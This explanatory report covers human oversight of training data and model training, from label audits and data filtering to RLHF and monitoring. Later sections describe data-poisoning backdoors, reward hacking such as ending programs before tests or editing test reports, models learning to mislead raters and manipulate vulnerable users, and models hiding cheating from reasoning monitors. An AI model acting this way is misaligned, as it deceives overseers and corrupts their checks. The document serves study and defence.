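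Labels depend on rules for assigning them, and sometimes nobody has written those rules. RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own. For example, they found scanned cheques under both "budget" and "invoice", and assigned them to "budget", where they were more common. Following the more common label is reasonable for sorting old documents, but the city cannot define "eligible" by what its officials usually did, because eligibility depends on the law.

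Nobody can write complete labelling rules in advance. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Contrary to their expectations, earlier studies of ImageNet's faults did not enable them to write reliable guidelines before they started, and trained annotators did not then produce reliable labels. Questions kept arising, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, so they revised the definitions and went back over images they had already labelled. The city should number each version of its rules and record which version each label follows, so that it knows which files to revisit after a change.

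Labelling errors can expose a bad rule. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) look for categories that AI models confuse when labelling documents. People then read the affected documents to determine whether the model, the written rule or the reference label is at fault. Tai and Li revise the rule and test it on documents not used in the diagnosis. This reduced the targeted errors in both published rulebooks they audited, though some revisions did not carry over from one model to another.

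Larson and Leach's audit offers a workable procedure for settling doubtful cases. Over about two years, seven student volunteers went through all 400,000 pages, checked whether each met the criteria for its category, and recorded "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure", plus a sample of the "yes" answers. A majority vote would take less effort, but Volkov and colleagues point out that voting reduces random errors without correcting a bias that the labellers share. The senior city official who settles a dispute should write down the reason, which can become a new rule. Some files will remain undecidable, perhaps because a payslip is missing. The city should exclude these rather than train the model on guesses, and count how many it excludes from each group of applicants.

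### Estimating the number of wrong labels

The city can now measure how well the old decisions follow its rules. In this invented audit, an official draws 500 of the 50,000 files at random, decides each one without seeing the original answer, and finds 15 wrong labels. The estimated error rate *p* is 15/500, or 3 per cent. For a sample of *n* files, the usual 95 per cent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.03 ± 0.015

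The true rate therefore lies roughly between 1.5 and 4.5 per cent. The best estimate for the whole dataset is 1,500 wrong labels, but the number could plausibly be from 750 to 2,250. Precision depends mainly on the size of the sample, so the city could use 500 files to estimate the error rate in a dataset of five million almost as precisely. The auditor would have to read 2,000 files to halve the margin of error.

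A label error rate of 3 per cent is ordinary, even in datasets that researchers use to evaluate models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. They used a model's predictions to flag labels that were probably wrong, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. If fewer than three of the five supported the original label, they counted it as an error. They estimated an average error rate of 3.3 per cent, ranging from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to 10.12 per cent for a collection of sketches. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

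Fuller audits have found more errors. Northcutt and colleagues put the rate for ImageNet at about 6 per cent. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and put it at about 12 per cent, probably in part because they revised the definitions. Larson and Leach found errors in 10.5 per cent of RVL-CDIP. They had earlier estimated 8.1 per cent from a random sample of 16,000 training pages, while the full count gave 8.97 per cent by a comparable definition. Sampling error alone does not explain that gap. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline cases and notice patterns that a sample would not reveal. The city's 3 per cent may therefore be too low.

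An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are concentrated. In RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach found errors in 1.5 per cent of résumés but 31.3 per cent of letters, and many of the mislabelled letters were memos. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated that 6.49 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test for language models, contained errors, but found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they analysed. If 5 per cent of the city's applicants have irregular earnings, a random sample of 500 will include only about 25, so the auditor should draw a separate, larger sample from that group.

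Errors in the test files deserve particular attention because they distort every later measurement. The best reported model on RVL-CDIP scores 98.8 per cent even though about a tenth of the labels are wrong, so it must agree with most of the wrong ones. Wrong labels can also hide real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up fifteen popular tests and found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school maths problems.

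A random sample measures the error rate but corrects few errors, in this case 15 out of perhaps 1,500. To find more, the team can search where errors are likely. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an AI auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 answers in a medical test set as probably wrong, and physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed. However, a targeted search cannot replace the random sample. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) reports corrections to questions that one system had answered confidently but had been marked wrong on, and notes that only a random audit would reveal the overall error rate.

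Automated searches also tend to miss systematic errors. A model trained on consistently wrong labels learns the mistake, so its predictions agree with the labels and the search doesn't flag them. Larson and Leach found Northcutt and colleagues' technique unreliable on RVL-CDIP for this reason, so they read every page instead.

### Agreement between labellers and the zero-failure rule

The audit of 500 files depends on one official's judgement, so the city should check whether a second person would reach the same answers. Suppose two officials independently decide the same files. They agree on 90 per cent of them, and each marks 80 per cent "eligible". Much of this agreement could be chance. If both answered at random in those proportions, they would both say "eligible" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases and "not eligible" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, a total of 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses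 the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.69

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Larson and Leach obtained 0.74 on 1,500 pages with a related measure for more than two labellers, and by convention both values count as "substantial". That description is too generous. In every 100 files, each of the city's officials refuses 20, but they agree on only 15 of those refusals, so the second official would give a grant to one in four applicants whom the first would refuse. A city worried about wrongful refusals should look at this figure as well as kappa.

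When an auditor finds no errors, the interval formula gives an error rate of exactly zero with no margin, which no sample can prove. The zero-failure rule instead gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random files are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2 per cent and 149 files, this is 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.049, just under 5 per cent. An auditor who finds no errors in 149 random files can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 2 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 clean files, and below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

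This rule is useful for accepting a batch of new labels, but only if the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand and counts every error. An auditor who finds one wrong label, corrects it and keeps drawing new samples of 149 files until one has no errors has not shown that the error rate is low. Small groups are again a problem, because even if all 25 files from people with irregular earnings are correct, this only rules out error rates above about 11 per cent for that group.

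### Unfair decisions that pass every check

Suppose the regulations tell officials to average an applicant's income over the year, but the office has always used the best month. Among 2,500 applicants with irregular earnings, it wrongly refused 750. The sample of 500 will include about seven or eight of these refusals. Auditors from the same office will mark them correct, as its reviewers would, which raises their measured agreement. They may find no errors in a batch of 149 files. The auditors will report an error rate of 3 per cent when the true rate is about 4.5 per cent.

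Larger samples would not help, because each of these checks compares a decision with someone's idea of the right answer and cannot test whether that idea is correct. The city needs a comparison from outside the office. Its benefits lawyer could decide a sample of files directly from the regulations. An analyst could compare refusal rates between people with steady and irregular earnings but the same yearly income. Successful appeals are also worth reading, although they cover only applicants who knew they could appeal and had the energy to.

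Even then, the regulations themselves may be unfair, and perfectly accurate labels would carry that unfairness into the model. Only the council can settle whether the regulations are fair. No audit of the 50,000 files can find people who never applied because the form put them off.

### Labels written by AI models

AI models now write many labels because they are much cheaper than human labellers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares AI and human labels for training classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. A set of 25,000 AI labels cost $29, against $316 for the full set of human labels, and produced better classifiers with three of the four base models tested. But the classifiers trained on AI labels made a larger share of their errors with over 90 per cent confidence. That share was 2–14 per cent with human labels, 11–30 per cent with one AI labeller and 21–39 per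 cent with another. Reviewers who saw only the cases in which a classifier was unsure would therefore miss more of its mistakes if it had been trained on AI labels.

Asking people to approve an AI's labels is a weak safeguard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. The majority labels matched 40 per cent of an AI model's suggestions among people who had not seen them, and 81 to 87 per cent among people who had. Seeing the suggestions did not save time, but people felt more confident.

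When Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels as the answer key, the AI's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its labels had not changed. High agreement between labellers is not reassuring either, since they may all be copying the same suggestion. The task was subjective and the labellers were not specialists, so experts applying clear rules might be less easily swayed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a simple precaution in which the AI's label stays hidden until the person has decided, and an expert then settles the disagreements.

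Small labelling errors can seriously distort conclusions drawn from the totals. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos lean further to the right than another's. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. This risk did not correlate with how well human labellers agreed. The city would face the same risk if it used AI labels to compare refusals between districts.

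Using 100 human labels and no AI labels kept the false discovery rate at around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when human and AI labels were mixed without correction. But even with 1,000 human labels, about 20 per cent of conclusions were wrong, including failures to detect real differences.

People therefore still have to write the rules, label a random sample without seeing the AI's answers, and compare the error rates for different groups. They should repeat these checks whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. AI can help them find suspicious labels, but *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) recommends first checking on a small set with known answers that the model rarely flags correct labels as wrong.

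### Overseeing a filter when nobody can read the data

People could read all of the 50,000 aid decisions if they had to, but not all the text used to train a large language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading day and night would need roughly 3,000 years to read them all. At this scale, people oversee the filter by deciding what it should remove, choosing its word list and threshold, and reading samples of what it removed and kept.

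O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models that anyone can download and modify. Their filter starts with a word search that takes little computation and lets through the roughly 92 per cent of documents that contain fewer than two listed terms. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then scores the rest, and the filter removes those above a threshold. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

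Setting the threshold means deciding which mistakes to accept. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search caught, including 9.36 per cent of the documents for the final phase of training. Using the classifier in that phase reduced the share to 4.96 per cent and kept more harmless science. A person should set the threshold after reading documents near it, because nobody can tell from a percentage whether the filter has removed weapons research or a guide to vaccines.

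The filtered models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), had much less knowledge of the hazardous topics and no loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool, so filtering does not replace controls on use.

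Later work casts some doubt on how lasting the effect is. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained without medical text needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This result is not directly comparable with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested answers to questions about hazardous biology. Still, an overseer should not assume that what a filter removes stays out of the model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image generators, where further training increased the rate of unsafe images even when all the new data were safe.

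*No Safe Dose* also points out that a dataset with "0 per cent" unsafe images is clean only according to the labeller that checked it, and this applies to any filter. *DETER* acknowledges the same difficulty, because one classifier both filtered its training data and defined part of its test. A team should therefore check a filter with people or with a separately built classifier. Even if 299 randomly chosen documents are all clean, up to 1 per cent of the dataset may still be harmful, which is a million documents in every hundred million.

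According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and whether a text is harmful often depends on context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could filter out dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, and later train it back into a model for approved users. Someone would then have to decide which users to approve.

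### Poisoned data

An attacker may also poison the data by deliberately adding harmful documents. Researchers had assumed that this would become harder as datasets grew, because the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a particular phrase.

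The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In smaller experiments with other effects, including compliance with harmful requests, the number of malicious documents also mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the attack. Souly and colleagues did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters in this way, so the pattern may not hold for today's biggest systems.

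Random sampling offers almost no protection against so few documents. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset in the study would contain 260 million documents, and a random check of 4,000 would have less than a 0.4 per cent chance of including any of the 250. Controls have to start with the sources, by establishing who can change them, when the team copied them, and whether the copy differs from earlier ones. Testers can also look for hidden triggers in the finished model, though they may not know what to look for. In the city's case, someone with access to the old records could alter a few hundred decisions. Comparing the dataset with a sealed archive would reveal the changes, even if each one looked plausible.

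### China's sampling rules

China has set numerical limits for some of these checks. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654, has been in force since 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services for the public. Providers must test a random sample from every source before collecting data from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. They must repeat the test on the data they collect, then filter all of it before training.

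An appendix gives reference methods for assessing the result. Assessors check by hand at least 4,000 random items of each data type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. They also check at least 10 per cent of the data with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and at least 98 per cent of these items must be clean. The hand check is reasonably precise, with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points at the pass mark, however large the dataset. The machine check covers much more data but may repeat the filter's mistakes if it uses the same keywords. Neither check is likely to find 250 poisoned documents.

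The rules for labelling are stricter. Labellers must pass an assessment, and nobody may both label and review within the same task. For labels that teach the model to do a task, providers check a sample of every batch by hand and redo the batch if they find inaccuracies. For labels meant to make the model's answers safer, a reviewer must approve every item.

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The same sampling methods can therefore serve safety or censorship, depending on who defines the target. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, also questions how strictly anyone will enforce the rules, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

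Two companion standards took effect on the same day. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology Generative AI Data Annotation Security Specification* (2025), GB/T 45674, covers labelling platforms, rules, staff and checks, while GB/T 45652 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, developers must attach source details to the data, such as web addresses and the names of datasets and organisations.

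### Signing off the dataset and removing items later

A signature on a dataset means little unless it refers to one exact version and to limits that the team set before seeing the results. Suppose the city decided in advance that the upper end of the error interval must be below 5 per cent, both overall and for people with irregular earnings. The overall figure of 4.5 per cent passes, but in the separate sample for irregular earnings the lawyer finds that about 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. The approving official should then refuse to sign until someone has decided all 2,500 of those files again. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 52 working days. The manager responsible for the launch date would have a reason to avoid that delay, so someone else should be the approver.

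The approval should also state what the dataset is for and what it lacks, such as applicants who gave up before finishing the form. Some of this documentation will help meet Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. The approval should lapse when the rules behind the labels change.

The city may later have to remove files, perhaps because a court declares a group of refusals unlawful or someone discovers that a clerk falsified records. Each file therefore needs a permanent number that links it to its source, its label history, every dataset version that includes it and every model trained on those versions. Without the link to models, the city could remove falsified files from its archive but continue to use a model trained on them.

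A model keeps what it learned from a file even after the file is deleted from the dataset. The reliable way to remove it is to train the model again without the file, from the beginning or from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the file was used. This takes little computation for a dataset of 50,000 aid decisions, but for a large language model it may be too expensive to do for every request. Training the finished model to suppress the unwanted material is a poor substitute. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred more training steps are usually enough to undo such safeguards. A developer who doubts a source should therefore leave it out at the start, or add it late in training, when an earlier checkpoint is still available.

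## Human oversight of model training

An approved dataset does not settle what a model will learn from it. Developers could use the same 50,000 aid decisions to train a model that copies past officials, predicts who will appeal, or picks out files that need a second look. Someone has to choose between these, and more choices follow until training ends. The city might assign them like this (all details are invented):

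| Decision | Who decides | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should predict | Head of the aid office, with the benefits lawyer | The outcome the city wants, the measurable stand-in for it, and how the two can differ |
| Which scores lead to a proposal to refuse | Head of the aid office, using the developers' figures | The threshold and the expected number of errors of each kind |
| Whether to start training | Manager outside the development team | Dataset version, conditions for starting, evidence that the team met them |
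| How people should rate outputs | Senior official who instructs the raters | Version of the instructions, each rating, each disagreement |
| When to halt the run | Any engineer on duty | Time, reason, latest measurements |
| Whether to resume, and from which checkpoint | Lead developer, with that manager's approval | Checkpoint, what has changed, how much work the team discarded |
| Which checkpoint to keep | Tester who did not train the model | Results for every candidate, including the rejected ones |

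Training on 50,000 forms takes minutes or hours, so the city can start again if something goes wrong. A large language model may train for months at enormous expense, so its developers need people who watch the run and can interrupt it.

### Choosing the objective

Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a number. In the common method that Pfau and Jung describe, this number is the average loss over the *m* training examples:

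average loss = (1/*m*) × [*L*(example 1) + *L*(example 2) + … + *L*(example *m*)]

The loss *L* measures how bad the model's prediction is for one example. People choose which prediction counts as right and how much weight each kind of error gets. Pfau and Jung recommend a loss that the overseer can understand. The head of the aid office can understand a count of wrong proposals, but probably not the logistic loss, which grows smoothly as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Engineers usually need the smooth loss for training, but they can report the count beside it.

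A well-known example of a wrong objective is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. It predicted each patient's health care costs, which are easy to find in the records and usually higher for sicker people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system had spent less on them, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

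The usual checks would not have caught the problem. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out, the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients, so a tester who compared accuracy between the groups would have found nothing wrong. Doctors could also enrol patients on their own judgement, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that this corrected only a small part of the bias. A low score looks unremarkable to a doctor who sees it for a single patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect a prediction of cost, that compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. It also notes that the finding comes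 from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

Changing the objective worked much better than relying on the doctors. When the researchers and the algorithm's manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent on their measure. A team can look for such problems before training. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* describes a way to compare possible targets, such as total costs and the number of chronic conditions, using only 1,024 patients, or 3 per cent of the available data.

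The city's developers might take a similar shortcut and train the model to avoid refusals that applicants later overturn, because successful appeals are easy to count. The model would then learn that refusing people who never appeal, perhaps because they read the language poorly or are too ill to write, carries no penalty, and its measured error rate would fall. To prevent this, the record of the objective should name the people for whom the stand-in is likely to differ from the real aim, so that testers know whom to check.

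### Setting the thresholds

Many models produce a score, and people decide what should happen at each score. Suppose the aid model estimates the probability *p* that an applicant is eligible. A wrongful refusal does harm *R*, and a wrongful grant does harm *G*. Proposing a refusal then does less expected harm than proposing a grant if

*p* × *R* < (1 − *p*) × *G*, which means *p* < *G* / (*R* + *G*)

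If the council considers a wrongful refusal nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, the model should propose refusal only when *p* is below 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Many programs use 0.5 by default, so an engineer who leaves the setting unchanged treats the two errors as equally bad without asking the council.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in ten applicants with a score of 0.1 are eligible. Testers need to confirm this separately for people with irregular earnings. The city could also have the model make no proposal for scores between 0.1 and 0.5, so that reviewers start from the file in doubtful cases.

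### Deciding whether to start

The start of a training run is a good moment for control because there is no model yet to steal or misuse, and the developer has not yet spent the money for the run. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees have moved from work on more capable models to alignment projects.

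Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. If the company kept this up, it would delay the full automation of such research by about two weeks. However, these figures don't measure whether the model will be better aligned or its files harder to steal, which were the stated reasons for the six-week delay, and six weeks of work could help with both.

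Anthropic alone made this decision and could reverse it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would make such decisions less voluntary. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these proposals but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

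A smaller team can apply the same principle without the politics. It should write down its conditions for starting a run well before the launch date, and give someone outside the team the power to hold the run until the team meets them. For the city, one condition would be that the approving official has signed the exact version of the dataset the developers are about to use.

### Training on human ratings

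Some tasks have no single correct answer to use as a label. There are many good ways to explain a refusal to an applicant, for example. Developers therefore often train language models on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people first compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the scores correspond to probabilities:

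P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If answer A scores one point more than B, the reward model expects people to prefer it 73 per cent of the time. A lead of two points corresponds to 88 per cent. Finally, the main model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. To keep the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, developers usually subtract a penalty:

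training objective = average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved. People choose β. If it is too small, the model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and if it is too large, the model hardly learns.

Overseers can influence training from human feedback by choosing the raters, writing their instructions and deciding how long they may spend on each answer. These choices matter more than they would in ordinary quality control because the reward model generalises from a limited number of judgements to millions of new answers. For example, if the raters prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident.

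Scoring well without doing the task is known as reward hacking. In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a model to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. The model learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people watching. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes three ways for models that write code to cheat, which the researchers deliberately left open in their training tasks. A model could define an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". Models that learn to cheat on trivial tasks can also become more likely to cheat on serious ones.

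When people rate a model's answers, the model can raise its score by becoming more convincing, even if its answers are no better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts, or solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models persuaded the raters more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests a rater was likely to try.

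The models in that experiment were small and the raters were in a hurry, but later studies had similar results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. An overseer who read a random sample of conversations would probably have found the models well behaved. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang, Hu and colleagues, found that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth of what they told users. The problem has also reached the public. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered its users.

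A rising average rating is therefore weak evidence of progress. Developers should also have experts check a sample of the highest-rated answers, with access to the sources and as much time as they need, and record what share are wrong. If that share rises along with the ratings, the model is learning to persuade. Tests that the model can neither see nor change are even better where the task allows them.

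### Models that help people judge

Experts are scarce and have limited time, and some work is too long or too difficult even for them to check. Developers therefore use models to help people judge other models. The assisting model may criticise an answer before a person rates it, debate another model while a person judges, or flag suspicious passages in a long record.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that helps people review code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. When it reviewed code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. It also reported mistakes that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested a helper while a large model was in training. The researchers gave GPT-4o simple instructions to look for reward hacking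 in coding tasks. It did much better when it could read the other model's chain of thought, the reasoning written before an answer, than when it saw only actions and outputs. In that reasoning, the model often stated outright how it planned to get around the task. GPT-4o was the weaker of the two models, so the result is encouraging for people who must supervise systems more capable than their tools.

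That advantage may shrink as the gap in ability between overseer and model widens. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues used games between language models to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 Elo points stronger. A chess player facing an opponent that much stronger would expect to score about 9 per cent. The overseer's estimated success rate was 52 per cent in debates, but only 10 per cent in games where it had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in code.

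Critics of AI-assisted oversight also object that nobody checks the helper. Suppose a person misses 30 per cent of serious errors and an AI helper misses 20 per cent. If both examine everything and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 6 per cent (0.3 × 0.2). But if the person looks only where the helper points, the pair miss at least 20 per cent. People tend to do the latter, as Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment suggested. The mistakes may also be related. Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

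Asking the helper for evidence that a person can check answers part of the objection. If a helper reports a bug and supplies an input that makes the program fail, an engineer can confirm the bug by running the program on that input, without trusting the helper. When the helper reports nothing, there is no evidence to check, so people still have to examine some of the work it has passed. It is also worth choosing a helper from a different developer to make shared blind spots less likely.

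### Watching a run

People overseeing a training run mostly look at a few measurements. For a model that learns from labels, Pfau and Jung compare the error on the training data with the error on separate validation data, and both with a baseline such as human performance. If the training error keeps falling while the validation error rises, the model is memorising its examples. In reinforcement learning, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment* tracks metrics including the rate of reward hacking, the KL divergence, and how often the model's reasoning contains words associated with hacking. A sudden jump in reward is as suspicious as a fall, because it can mean that the model has found a way to hack the reward.

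For each measurement, the team should decide in advance which value triggers an alert and which halts the run. Otherwise, engineers who have waited weeks for a result will find reasons to let the run continue.

Measurements cannot show everything, so people also need to read some of what the model writes, and they can read very little of it. Suppose a model produces 10 million outputs during training and 1 in 10,000 has a serious flaw, which makes 1,000 flawed outputs. A team has time to read 2,000. If it picks them at random, its chance of seeing even one flaw is

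1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.18, or 18 per cent

Even a mediocre automated monitor greatly improves these odds. Suppose it flags half of the flawed outputs and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag 500 flawed outputs and about 10,000 sound ones. If the team reads 2,000 of these roughly 10,500 outputs at random, about 95 will be flawed (2,000 × 500/10,500).

The same arithmetic suggests what to improve next:

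| Monitor | Outputs flagged | Flawed outputs among the 2,000 a team can read |
|---|---|---|
| Catches half the flaws, 0.1% false alarms | About 10,500 | About 95 |
| Catches every flaw, 0.1% false alarms | About 11,000 | About 180 |
| Catches half the flaws, 0.01% false alarms | About 1,500 | All 500 that it flagged |

Cutting the monitor's false alarms to a tenth helps this team far more than making it catch every flaw, because the readers' time is the bottleneck. If a single missed flaw could be disastrous, catching every flaw would help far more.

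In the first case, the monitor also misses 500 flawed outputs. These are very hard to find because only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged outputs is flawed, so reading another 2,000 would give a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. Planting known flaws is an easier way to estimate how much the monitor misses. If the monitor flags 100 of 200 planted errors, it catches about 50 per cent, give or take 7 points. This estimate holds only for flaws that resemble the planted ones, so it does not cover tricks that nobody has thought of.

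### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Lowering a model's reward whenever a working monitor flags its output can make the monitor ineffective. In later experiments, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* penalised models for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the models continued to cheat but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning.

Google did something similar by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26 per cent, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent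 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). After Google stopped showing graders the reasoning, the model in a comparable run mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

For every 100 shortcuts at the beginning of the run, the model admitted 89 in its reasoning and left about 11 unmentioned. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end, of which the model admitted 80 and left about 46 unmentioned. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have seen admissions fall by 10 per cent while shortcuts rose by about a quarter. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the direction matches OpenAI's result. This happens because a model can reduce such a penalty by cheating less or by writing less about it, and the second is often easier to learn.

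Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A team can still act on what the monitor finds, by halting the run or repairing the task that made the shortcut possible. This is safer, but if engineers repeatedly change the training and restart until the monitor flags nothing, they may select a model that the monitor cannot read. They should reserve at least one check, such as a set of hidden tests, that never influences training or the choice of what to train next.

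### Comparing checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints throughout a training run, and the last one is not always the best. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against one reward model and used a larger one to stand in for human judgement. The score from the first kept rising, while the score from the second rose and then fell. A developer who monitored only the first score would have trained for too long and kept a worse model.

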